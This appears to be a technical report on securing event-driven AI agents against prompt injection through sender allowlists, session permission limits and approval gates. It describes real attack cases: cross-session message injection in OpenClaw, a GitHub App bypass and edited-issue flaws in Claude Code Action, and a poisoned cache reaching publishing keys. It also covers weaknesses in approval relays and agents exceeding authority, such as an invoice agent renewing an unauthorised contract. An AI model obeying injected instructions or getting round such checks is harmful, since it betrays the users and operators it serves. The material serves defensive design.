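### Messages from other agent sessions

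Some events come from another agent session. That session belongs to the user, but a model wrote the message, and the model may have read text from a stranger.

OpenClaw used to store a message from another session as if the user had typed it. Neither the receiving model nor the software that builds the agent's long-term memory had a way to distinguish it from user input. An attacker who influenced one session could therefore give instructions to any other session that the first session was allowed to contact. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the fix labels each such message as coming from another session and keeps it out of long-term memory. The label helps only if the model responds to it with more caution.

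Claude Code also labels these messages. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that a message from another session never counts as the user's consent, so it can't answer a permission prompt. Any Claude Code command in the message arrives as plain text and doesn't run. The software enforces these limits. Claude Code also instructs the receiving Claude not to change its configuration because another session asked, but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

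Within a single machine, the sender check works by operating-system account, so it keeps out other people who use the same computer but not necessarily other programs that the user runs. Users can set a session to accept, hold or refuse messages from other sessions.

If the user makes no choice, Claude Code compares the permission modes of the two sessions. A session that asks for permission accepts messages unless the sender identifies itself as skipping permission prompts. A session that skips prompts holds each message for the user's approval unless the sender identifies itself as skipping them too. Two sessions that skip prompts can therefore exchange messages without approval, although a hostile instruction would face the fewest checks there. A company that runs such sessions alongside one that reads public tickets should probably set the prompt-skipping sessions to refuse messages.

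### Write access on public repositories

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository, and GitHub delivers the resulting event. A signature check would confirm only that the event came from GitHub, so a stranger's issue would pass. The official agent integrations therefore check whether the account that triggered the event has write access, meaning permission to change the repository's contents.

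GitHub applies this rule to its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. Only users with write access can trigger it, and GitHub states that comments from anyone else "are never presented to the agent". According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), since August 2025 Copilot has responded to feedback on a pull request only when someone with write access mentions it by name, so maintainers can discuss its work without triggering it. Copilot can also run event-triggered automations. By default, these ignore events from users without write access, but the owner can remove this restriction.

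Write access is a sensible test because it compares the sender's authority with the agent's. Someone who can already change the code gains little by tricking an agent into changing it, so the agent is less useful to them as a confused deputy. This works only if the agent can't do more than the sender. If the agent also holds the keys for publishing releases, a contributor with write access but no publishing rights could still gain by tricking it into publishing one.

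Anthropic's GitHub integration, Claude Code Action, has a similar rule, and security researchers have found several gaps in it. RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check let through every GitHub App, a type of bot account, whatever its permissions. An outsider could create an app and use it to open an issue, and by default the agent that read the issue could change code and workflow files. The developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrators had installed any app active there. Anthropic's own repositories also used the integration. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account by default.

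Text can also change after the check. RyotaK showed that someone with permission to edit issues could alter a trusted user's issue before Claude read it. Claude Code Action now ignores issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a later flaw in version 1.0.185. The permission check and the cut-off time for comments referred to different events, so text from a user without write access could enter a run that a maintainer had authorised. Sood's employer, CodeAnt AI, found the flaw and sells code-review software, but the report gives the exact version tested, so others can check the claim.

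Some projects write the check themselves. OpenWrt, a router software project, has a workflow file called *Claude Code Review* that starts Claude only when the repository's owner, a member or a collaborator asks for a review. These labels describe a person's relationship to the project, which is close to write access but not always the same.

A project that wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports can't require write access from the people who file them. Claude Code Action has a setting that lets users without write access trigger the agent. Anthropic's documentation calls the setting risky and recommends it only for workflows with very limited permissions. However, Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone trigger the agent, and many projects inherited that setting. RyotaK lists the attack on Cline as a case where someone exploited a similar configuration.

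### When a trusted sender carries a stranger's text

The main objection to this position is that the list checks who sent an event, not who wrote its contents, so a build alert can still include a stranger's note. On GitHub, a maintainer may also assign a stranger's issue to Copilot. Because such issues can contain hidden instructions, GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments before Copilot reads them, but visible instructions still reach Copilot.

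An allowlist also checks only incoming events, not what the agent reads afterwards. Even a perfect sender check would have approved the developer's request in the Supabase demonstration and the analyst's request in the firewall-log attack. In both cases, the agent then fetched the hostile text itself.

People who favour allowlists reply that the list was only ever meant as a first gate. It stops the easiest attacks, where a stranger writes directly to the agent. To get past it, an attacker has to find a trusted system that will repeat their text, which takes more knowledge and usually more time. The list also leaves fewer events for the slower and more expensive controls behind it. If an approved sender turns out to repeat strangers' text, the company can remove it from the list or ask it to send less.

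This reply is a good reason to have an allowlist, but a weaker reason to make it the main boundary. How far a company can rely on the list depends on how many of the agent's events were written by the people on it. A personal assistant that takes messages from one phone gets nearly all its events from its owner, so the list provides most of the protection. A support agent gets nearly all its events from strangers, so a list that kept them out would stop the agent from doing its job. For agents between these two, the company has to know which senders send only what they wrote themselves, and it then needs a way to track strangers' text after it comes in.

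### Applying the list to the small company

The allowlist works best for the on-call engineer's chat messages. The company can pair the engineer's account, store its permanent ID and check that ID even in group chats. It should update the list when someone else goes on call, because a forgotten entry gives the previous engineer access to an agent with root rights. The list can't detect a thief using the engineer's account or phone, so the account needs strong login protection. The list also lets through any text the engineer pastes in, whoever wrote it.

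For build alerts, the company should require an HMAC signature with a timestamp. This stops outsiders from forging alerts, but a genuine alert can still quote an outside contributor's note. The company can limit the alert to the run number, the branch and the result, which leaves little room for an outsider's text. The agent would lose some useful detail, and it might read the note anyway when it opens the build log to find the fault. The company could instead follow GitHub's example and forward alerts only for changes by people with write access. An employee would then have to look at failed builds from outside contributors.

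A sender allowlist can't separate safe support tickets from dangerous ones, because the ticket system sends them all. The company can only admit every ticket or none. Requiring customers to log in would make it easier to trace an attacker and block the account afterwards, but anyone can become a customer. An employee could read each ticket and forward the harmless ones, so that the agent received tickets only from a known person. But the employee might miss an instruction disguised as a diagnostic report, and the company would lose much of the time it hoped to save. If the company wants the agent to read tickets as they arrive, it has to accept text from strangers and rely on other protections.

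## Second position: limit what each session can do

The small company can't keep strangers' text away from an agent that reads public tickets. People who make session limits their main boundary assume that a hostile event will eventually reach the model and that the model will follow its instructions, so they give the session too little authority to do serious harm.

### Planning for a successful attack

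The danger of a hostile ticket depends on how likely the agent is to follow it and the most damage the agent could then do to the company. An attacker can raise the likelihood by making the ticket more persuasive, but the company limits the damage in advance through accounts, credentials and network rules that work the same way whatever the ticket says. If the session can only save draft replies, the possible damage stays small even when the agent is almost certain to follow the ticket.

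In some tests, p has been close to 1. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. On average, 90.55 per cent of attacks succeeded against agents that decide one step at a time, and 79.05 per cent against agents that plan first. The attacks were carefully crafted, and newer models may resist more of them, but a low L protects the company at any success rate.

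OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to decide. For the operations agent with root rights, that is the loss of every server. According to the guide, even if outgoing messages need approval, the agent has still read the private records and could disclose them by another route, so the company has to limit what the session can read as well as what it can send.

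These limits have to work outside the model, because a system prompt that forbids an action is only more text. In guidance published in September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and three AWS specialists wrote that "the model is never the control," according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend that an agent's database query return only the records its user may see. Someone who persuades the agent to reveal more still can't get the other records, because the model never received them.

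### Choosing which channels reach a session

Anthropic explains that a channel installed in Claude Code can't push events into a session until the user names it for that session, even if the project's configuration file lists it. The company deploying the agent can therefore install its ticket channel and switch it on only in the session that handles tickets. This depends on whoever starts each session typing the right names.

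Administrators have two settings that users can't override. One turns channels on or off for the whole organisation. Channels are off by default on Team and Enterprise plans, and on by default for organisations that use API keys from Anthropic's developer console. This setting doesn't apply to users outside an organisation. The other setting replaces Anthropic's list of approved channels with the organisation's own.

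Leaving that list empty doesn't block every channel, because a flag for testing home-made channels bypasses it. To block those too, an administrator has to keep the first setting off. Even then, the channel's server connects and its tools work, so Claude may be able to send messages through a channel that can't deliver any to it. Both settings control which events come in, so the company needs other limits on what the session does with them.

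### Restricting tools and credentials

The simplest rule allows or denies a tool by name, which is often too coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting when the agent may use a tool, which arguments it may supply, how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) inherits. For example, the company could offer a restart tool only to the engineer's session, accept only the login service as its target, and return a short status instead of the full log.

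Developers often have to add checks on individual tool calls themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but don't authorise each call by default. Without that check, an agent given an e-mail tool to contact the engineer could also use it to write to a stranger.

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends default-deny, where software refuses every tool call that no rule allows. Help Net Security reports that the guidance calls this the most critical design pattern for agent security. The company can write the rules for a policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, which checks each call against them. It shouldn't rely on the model to choose the least powerful tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 models over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the models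 chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

A scoped credential is a key or token limited to named resources, operations and a period of time. In the process OpenAI describes, a request from a person or system prompts software to create a task token that records who asked, which agent is acting and for what purpose. A service outside the model's context exchanges that token for a short-lived credential for one resource and action, and the resource makes its own check before it acts. If the engineer asks for a restart, the session might receive a credential that works on the login service for ten minutes but that the customer database would reject.

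Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but an attacker can do a lot in ten minutes. Stopping the agent may leave a token active in another service, and cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way. The SANS and AWS guidance therefore recommends four responses at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions, block outgoing traffic, disable tools, and restrict data while increasing logging. It also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold.

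Even a narrow credential can permit the wrong action. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract. A limit on the amount wouldn't prevent such a renewal, so the company also has to define which tasks the payment credential may be used for.

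### Sandboxing files and the network

The agent's software can check a command against its tool rules, but it can't monitor other programs that the command starts. An attacker can therefore use an approved program to start a forbidden one. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system applies the same limits to every program the agent starts.

In January 2026, the company's internal attack-testing team published NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which treats three controls as mandatory for coding agents:

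- Block network connections except to known destinations, so that a hostile program can't send data out or let an attacker control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the workspace, the folder that holds the current task, because some files elsewhere run automatically when a user opens a terminal.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files everywhere, including in the workspace, because these files can start programs outside the sandbox.

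NVIDIA arranges the exceptions in tiers. Critical files are protected by a company-wide list that users can't override. The agent can freely read and write files in the workspace, except configuration files. Each company can also allow specific operations outside the workspace, and the sandbox denies everything else unless the user approves it case by case. NVIDIA also recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's environment and clearing out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

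This guidance suits a coding agent on a programmer's laptop better than an operations agent. A coding agent does most of its work in one folder, while an operations agent has to make changes on other servers. If its sandbox permits a connection to a production server and the agent logs in there with root rights, the sandbox protects the agent's own machine but not the server, so the company still has to limit what the agent's credential allows.

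### Separate sessions and the operating-system analogy

The kernel, the core of an operating system, checks users' requests and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so the system doesn't rely on users to behave well. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need the same separation. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the software around it is the kernel, tools are system calls (requests to the kernel), and the context is memory. Many OpenClaw-style agents run the model, tools, memory and file access in one trust domain, so nothing with higher privilege checks them.

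The researchers tried 16 attacks on four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Nanobot blocked all five attacks that a sandbox should stop, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. Small mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. These results support sandboxing, but only where the sandbox covers every route an attack could take.

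All four agents let one user extract data from another user's session. A company that opens a separate chat for each event source may therefore get little protection. The sessions also need separate files, long-term memory and credentials, preferably under separate operating-system accounts.

The analogy doesn't hold inside the context, where nothing reliably keeps data from acting as instructions. Separate sessions stop a public ticket from influencing the engineer's request, as long as nothing copies the ticket's text from one session to the other.

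### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this separation into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** It "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- **[B]** It "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **[C]** It "can change state or communicate externally".

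An agent that needs all three can start a new session with a fresh context window. Otherwise, Meta says it should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, but [C] also covers changing state, so Meta's rule also applies when a ticket makes an agent delete a backup.

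The company's original session has all three properties. Without [A], it could take requests from the engineer and repair live servers. But to diagnose the login fault, it would have to open logs that contain visitors' text, so it would have [A] again. Meta's example of an internal coding agent avoids this by filtering every source by author, but the company can't easily do that with a server log.

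Without [B], the session could read anything and experiment in a test environment, but it couldn't repair the live service. Without [C], it could read tickets and private logs and prepare an answer. Meta counts a session as [AB] even if it sends messages, as long as they go only to trusted recipients or a person checks them first. No session with only two of the properties can do the whole job, so the company has to divide the work or supervise it.

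Meta also allows some configuration changes during a session. An agent could research an error on the web as [AC], then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web would still be in the context, but it couldn't make the agent send out what it reads there.

To apply the rule, a developer has to know what a session can reach. Cline's issue sorter could read public code and write to issues, so a developer might have classed it as [AC]. But it also shared a cache with the release job, and through that cache it could reach the publishing keys, which gave it an indirect form of [B].

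The rule also doesn't address dangers other than injection. A [BC] session with root access satisfies it and can still delete the only copy of a backup by mistake. For this reason, Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. SANS and AWS recommend keeping unalterable copies of backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

### Deriving permissions from the task

Fixed permissions have to cover every task a session might receive, so they are usually wider than any one task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which sets permissions for each task given to a coding agent. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call uses the developer's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as an upper limit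 that later text can't raise.

A permission in CapScope is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. A tool call with arguments a runs only if the agent holds a pair whose e matches the tool's effect and whose φ(a) is true. When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent can receive (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that φ′(a) implies φ(a) for every a. Each sub-agent therefore gets no more authority than the ceiling allows.

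In one example, a sub-agent runs a project's tests, and the output contains a false notice with instructions to replace a signing key. The sub-agent is allowed to run tests but not to change source code, so CapScope blocks the change. Another sub-agent, which never ran those tests, can still repair the code.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with hostile text in five kinds of places and 75 runs per arrangement.

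| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One task policy shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the injected actions were things that programmers do every day. The model under CapScope still attempted the injected action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the permission check. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically.

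Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling omitted a permission they needed. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests found the right fix, but the fix never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The remaining three passed their tests but ran out of time. The average time was longer partly because agents kept repeating blocked calls. The study used one model and short tasks, so permission errors could be more common in a long server repair. CapScope doesn't prevent a leak that uses only permitted reads and writes.

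CapScope starts from a trusted request, but an event-driven agent doesn't always have one. If software derived permissions from a public ticket, the stranger who wrote the ticket would help choose them. The company can derive permissions from the engineer's messages, but it has to set permissions for tickets and build alerts in advance.

### The cost in completed work

Critics argue that tight limits make an agent safe by making it useless. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports the worst figures for such limits. Its system turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted kinds of action, the resources and the size of the effect. If the request is to summarise this month's records, for example, the system hides the export tool and rejects attempts to call it.

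Zhu and Wang tested this with three open-weight models. In 198 hostile or ambiguous trials, the system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 108 harmless trials, the agent completed no task outright and left 36 as drafts for review. When the researchers rescored the results with stricter limits, the unsafe drafts disappeared, but only 15 of the useful ones remained.

The certificates were not the only cause, because in 67 of the harmless trials the model called a tool incorrectly, which a better model or a retry might fix. The researchers also didn't run these trials without certificates, so we don't know how much of the loss the limits caused. The certificates also had a weakness. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the right resources in only 18 to 58 per cent. For a routine job such as answering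 tickets, a person who knows the system could probably write better limits.

Other systems preserve more useful work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes rules for each task and ordinary code checks every tool call against them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little change in completed tasks. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The main results used GPT-4o, an older model.

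*Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. Progent and the paper's own permission system both blocked every test attack. Under attack, agents using either system still completed about 59 per cent of banking tasks and 88 per cent of workspace tasks such as e-mail and scheduling. These benchmark tasks have clear goals. But during an outage, nobody may know which server needs changing until the agent has looked, so the limits would probably block legitimate steps more often.

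A related objection is that people remove limits as soon as they get in the way. For example, an engineer restores root rights during a night-time outage, and nobody removes them the next morning. Progent compares the new rules with the old ones whenever they change. New rules that allow nothing extra take effect automatically, and someone has to approve any others. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

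However, the main tests approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. So the low attack rate in those tests also depended on the model that wrote the rules leaving out what the attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

OpenAI recommends temporary permissions rather than permanent ones. It also recommends error messages that show which limit blocked the work, and warns that too much friction can drive employees to tools with fewer controls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. With these measurements, the company could widen only the rule that keeps blocking legitimate repairs.

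### Three sessions for the small company

The company could replace its single agent session with three, each with its own operating-system account, files, memory and credentials. Each would receive events from one source.

| Session | Events | Allowed | Not allowed | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Public tickets | Read tickets and login logs; save draft replies; send short reports to the engineer | Send replies; change servers; connect to other sites | [AB] |
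| Build | Build alerts | Read code and build logs; run tests in a sandbox; propose changes on its own branch | Read customer data; reach live servers; merge code; use publishing keys | [AC] |
| Operations | The on-call engineer's chat | Restart listed services; restore an earlier release | Read tickets or raw logs; use root rights; alter backups | [BC] |

When a customer reports a login error, the support session finds matching errors in the logs, drafts an answer and reports the fault to the engineer. The build session reports which release changed the login page. The engineer compares the two reports and asks the operations session to restore the previous release. The original agent could connect the error to the release itself, so the new arrangement takes more of the engineer's time.

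If the company later wants to send reports directly to the operations session, the reports should use fixed fields, such as a service name from a list, an error code and a time. A free-text summary could repeat a stranger's instructions, and the session would then have property [A].

A hostile ticket could still lead a session to put private log data in a draft or send the engineer a misleading report. A hostile build note could lead to a harmful code change that a reviewer misses. The operations session could restart the wrong service, or follow hostile instructions in text that the engineer pastes into the chat. But none of the three sessions has a credential that can install a program on a live server, copy the whole customer database or delete the backups.

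The company also loses some of the help it wanted. If a customer asks for a deleted file, none of the sessions can restore it from a backup. An employee has to do that from their own account, or the company has to let a session do it after someone approves the request.

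## Third position: require approval for consequential actions

If the small company let a session restore a customer's deleted file, it could also overwrite the customer's newer work or put one customer's file in another's account. People who make approval their main boundary would let the agent propose such an action but require something outside the model to authorise it each time. A person usually does this, though fixed rules or an automatic reviewer (a model that decides in a person's place) can handle some requests.

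### The case for approving each action

Some useful tasks require permission to take dangerous actions. Session limits can allow or forbid an action in advance, but whether it is safe often depends on facts that the rules don't cover. For example, the limits might let an agent delete last month's backup to free disk space, which is safe only if a newer backup works. An engineer who is asked to approve the deletion and knows that last night's backup failed can refuse it.

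Approval also works whatever the agent's reason for acting. Whether the agent is following an injected instruction or has misread a log, the command doesn't run until someone has looked at it. A sender allowlist doesn't help with the agent's own mistakes, and session limits help only when those mistakes lead to actions that exceed them.

Approval takes up people's time, so its supporters reserve it for consequential actions. *Guarded Commits* (2026) requires approval for actions with irreversible effects outside the system and leaves the agent's other work unreviewed. This rule would exempt rolling back a release, which the company can reverse but every customer would notice. Requiring approval for more actions catches more mistakes, but approvers who get too many requests stop reading them. The company could also ask for approval only when a proposal draws on untrusted text.

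### Separating proposals from changes

In May 2026, Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* described the propose-commit split, in which the model can gather evidence and draft a change, but only a separate gate can apply it. The article credits an unnamed survey, and its arguments match those in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems.

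Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools by what they do. Read tools query logs and other records, propose tools produce plans or draft changes, and execute tools apply changes to a live system. Every change has to pass a gate that the model can't bypass:

g(a, E, Π) = 1 if Π(a) = 1, I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1; otherwise g = 0

The proposed change is a, and Π is the policy on access and changes. The current state of the system is x, and x ⊕ a is the state after the change. The test I checks whether the new state keeps required properties, such as having at least two working login servers. E is the record of the tool calls and results behind the proposal, and the integrity test checks where this evidence came from and whether it is consistent. The gate allows the change only if all three tests pass.

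Policy can also require a person's approval. Bilal and colleagues would give that person a review bundle instead of the agent's chat transcript, so that an engineer can check the proposed change without following the whole conversation. The bundle contains the change, its preconditions, the checks completed, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system first, the steps for undoing it and links to the evidence.

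The evidence for this design is incomplete. The survey found fairly strong evidence on agents that read and diagnose, but much less on agents that change configurations. None of the studies it covers evaluated the procedure the survey proposes, and it found no study mainly about how well people work with an operational agent over long periods. A gate catches only what its rules and checks cover.

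The split fails if the agent can reach the server by another route. *Guarded Commits* points out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could use them to skip the approval step. If only the gate holds the credentials, an attacker who controls the agent can stop changes from going through but can't forge an approval. Approval therefore depends on the credential limits that the second position recommends.

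### How Claude Code forwards an approval request

A permission relay forwards an approval request to a person on another device and returns the answer. In Claude Code, the request appears as a dialog in the terminal, and a two-way channel, such as a chat bot, can relay it to a phone. Anthropic describes four steps:

1. Claude Code generates a request ID and sends it to the channel server, along with the tool's name, a description of the call and a preview of its arguments.
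2. The channel server forwards the request and the ID to the user's chat app.
3. The user replies "yes" or "no", followed by the ID.
4. The channel server passes this verdict to Claude Code, which ignores it unless the ID belongs to a request that is still open.

The terminal dialog stays open throughout, so someone at the computer can answer too. Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first and closes the other request. That answer allows or rejects only the one call, so approving one restart doesn't approve later ones.

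The verdict goes to Claude Code and never reaches the model, so the model can't misread it. But the reply has to match the expected format. If the engineer writes "approve it", the channel server passes the text to Claude as an ordinary message and the dialog stays open. If the engineer mistypes the ID, Claude Code drops the verdict without an error. In both cases the engineer may think the repair is under way while the session is still waiting.

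The relay covers tool calls such as running a command or writing a file. It doesn't cover requests to trust a new project or connect a new MCP server, which the user can answer only at the terminal.

### Matching a reply to a request

The request ID has five lowercase letters. Anthropic leaves out the letter l, because on a phone it can look like a 1 or a capital I, so each place has 25 possible letters:

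25⁵ = 9,765,625

The ID prevents a reply to one request from approving another. For example, the engineer might approve reading a log after someone at the terminal has already answered and Claude has moved on to asking for a server restart. The late reply carries the old ID, so it doesn't approve the restart. There are nearly ten million possible IDs, so even with ten requests open, a random ID would match one of them only about once in a million tries.

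The ID in a reply doesn't show who sent it. Everyone in a group chat can read the ID, and a program sending a thousand guesses a second could try every value in under three hours. The sender allowlist authenticates the reply, so Anthropic's example code checks the sender before it looks for a verdict. Otherwise, a stranger in the group could copy the ID and approve the command.

Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool calls. If the company adds a support employee to the allowlist so she can ask the agent questions, she can also approve server changes. If a trainee and the on-call engineer both receive a request, the trainee's approval can take effect before the engineer has finished reading. The company could keep a shorter list of approvers in the channel server, which already reads each reply before passing on the decision.

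### What the approver sees

Claude Code cuts the preview of a tool call's arguments to 200 characters. The preview shows the start of a shell command, or a file's path and the first part of its content. The channel server receives only the preview, so it can't show the approver the rest. A one-line restart command fits, but the approver would see at most a tenth of a 2,000-character repair script, and a harmful part could come later.

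The description has a different weakness, because Claude usually writes it for shell commands. If a fake diagnostic report has convinced Claude that a stranger's program will fix the login page, Claude will probably describe installing that program as a login repair. An approver who sees only the description is relying on the judgement that the approval was meant to check. Anthropic's sample channel shows only the tool's name and the description, and according to Anthropic's documentation, developers can omit the preview if they have room for only one line.

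The company's channel should always include the preview, and the engineer should refuse any command that doesn't fit in it. Narrow tools would make this easier. A tool that restores an earlier release needs only a service name and a release number. Both fit easily in 200 characters, and ordinary code can write the description from them.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) lists approval bypass as one of six categories of OpenClaw vulnerability. More generally, approval systems have failed when the action shown to the approver differed from the one that ran. The software should therefore generate the display from the exact stored request it will execute, and cancel the approval if that request changes.

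### What a grant should contain

A grant is a recorded approval for a stated action, target and set of parameters. "Go ahead" in a chat is too vague to be one, because software can't tell what it covers. A sound grant for restoring a customer's file would contain six things:

| Part of the grant | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restore a file | The agent deletes a file instead |
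| Target | Account 4127 | The file goes to another customer |
| Parameters | File name, backup date, no overwriting | An old version replaces newer work |
| Approver | The on-call engineer | Someone with no authority over backups approves |
| Expiry | Ten minutes | The agent acts next week, when nobody expects it |
| Single use | One attempt | The agent repeats the restore |

Approval has to come from outside the agent. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) states that a model's request for approval is not evidence that approval is permitted. Separate software has to check who may approve the action, what the approval covers and which conditions have yet to be met. If the engineer writes "yes, once tonight's backup has finished", the approval should not take effect until the backup system confirms that the backup is done. The paper also describes a placeholder error and warns that software must never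 fill in a missing decision with an approval.

Circumstances can change before an approved action runs. For example, the customer might upload a new version of the file while the engineer is reading the request. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes that each request list the facts it depends on, and that the service applying the change check whether they still hold. If one has changed, the service does nothing and the agent has to start again. Changes to anything else, such as another customer's upload, wouldn't block the restore. A short expiry leaves less time for the facts to change but doesn't replace the check.

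*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) measures how well a gate handles this problem with two probabilities:

- ICR = Pr(the action takes effect | its authorisation is no longer valid)
- VR = Pr(the action takes effect | its authorisation is still valid)

A good gate has a low invalid-commit rate (ICR) and high valid retention (VR). A gate that refused everything would have an ICR of 0, but its VR would also be 0.

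### Altered, reused and uncertain requests in KedgeFlow

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that enforces such grants. The agent submits a proposal, and a trusted controller checks it against policy and supporting evidence, which can include a person's review. If the proposal passes, the controller issues a signed grant. The agent then presents the grant to a gateway, which holds the server's credentials, keeps them from the agent, and checks the request before sending it on.

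KedgeFlow deals with three ways that a genuine approval can go wrong. The first is a substituted parameter. Suppose someone approves taking a test server out of service, and the agent presents that approval with the name of the production database instead. The gateway refuses because the approval is tied to the exact request and the name no longer matches. The approval also identifies the particular server, so it won't work on a replacement that reuses the old name.

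Simultaneous reuse is harder to prevent. Two tasks might present the same grant to two gateways at once, and if each gateway kept its own records, the grant would appear unused at both. KedgeFlow keeps one shared record and changes it from unclaimed to claimed in an indivisible step, so only one task can succeed. If the controller replaces a grant before anyone uses it, the new grant shares the old one's record, so it doesn't allow a second use.

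The third problem is a lost response. If the connection drops after the gateway sends a command but before the server responds, nobody knows whether the command ran. Sending it again could repeat a payment or a deletion, so KedgeFlow marks the outcome as unknown and treats the grant as used. The gateway can query the server for the outcome, but the query never resends the command. If the command didn't run, the company needs a new approval, which adds delay during an outage.

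In He and Yu's tests of the shared record, 32 or 128 clients competed for each single-use permission. Across 6,560 attempts on 82 permissions, exactly one client succeeded for each permission, and KedgeFlow refused the other 6,478 attempts. When 32 calls reached the gateway with the same grant, the test server made only one change. When the server made a change but returned an error, the gateway refused the second attempt. The gateway also refused requests with a changed target, changed parameters or a forged approval. All 58 tests of the software passed.

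The mechanism worked in He and Yu's tests, which ran on one computer with a simulated target and invented identities. The tests didn't cover crashes or real cloud services. A script played the part of the compromised agent, so the results don't show how often a real model would attempt such changes. The guarantee requires every route to the server to pass through the gateway, and it fails if someone restores the shared record from an old copy in which used grants still look unused.

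One test deliberately used a policy that was too permissive. The controller approved a harmful action and KedgeFlow carried it out exactly as approved, which shows that a precise grant doesn't prevent harm when the approval itself is wrong.

Two approvals that are reasonable on their own can also conflict. He and Yu describe a service that has three servers and needs at least two. If one approver agrees to take the first server offline while another agrees to take the second offline, only one is left and the service breaks. KedgeFlow doesn't yet coordinate separate grants, so the server-management software would have to check the number of working servers when it makes each change.

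### Asking a user on another device

Claude Code's relay relies on a chat account to identify the approver. Companies that already use an identity provider, the service that logs employees in, have another option. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a standard known as CIBA, which lets software ask for a user's consent on a separate device. One of their examples is a shopper who authorises a payment at a shop's terminal with a phone. For an agent, it would work like this:

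1. The agent's software proves its own identity to the identity provider and names the user whose consent it needs.
2. The provider returns a request ID and an expiry time.
3. The provider contacts the user's phone, confirms who the user is and asks for consent.
4. If the user agrees, the software receives an access token. It can check for the answer at intervals (poll), collect the token after a notice (ping) or have the provider deliver the token directly (push).

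CIBA's request ID must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, while the relay's five-letter ID contains about 23. The relay's ID has to be short because a person types it. Only software handles the CIBA ID, which stops working once the software has exchanged it for a token.

South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper, that CIBA suits agents because they can do other work while they wait. A Claude Code session, by contrast, waits at the dialog. South also says that CIBA's binding message can give the user "rich context" about the action, but the message is optional. Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping it short because it is meant to help the user match the request on one screen with the one on another. Their example is a five-character code, which would give an engineer no information about a command. ConnectID (2026), an Australian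 identity service, makes the message mandatory and requires it to state a purpose in readable language. That is more useful, but a message such as "repair the login service" still doesn't show which command will run.

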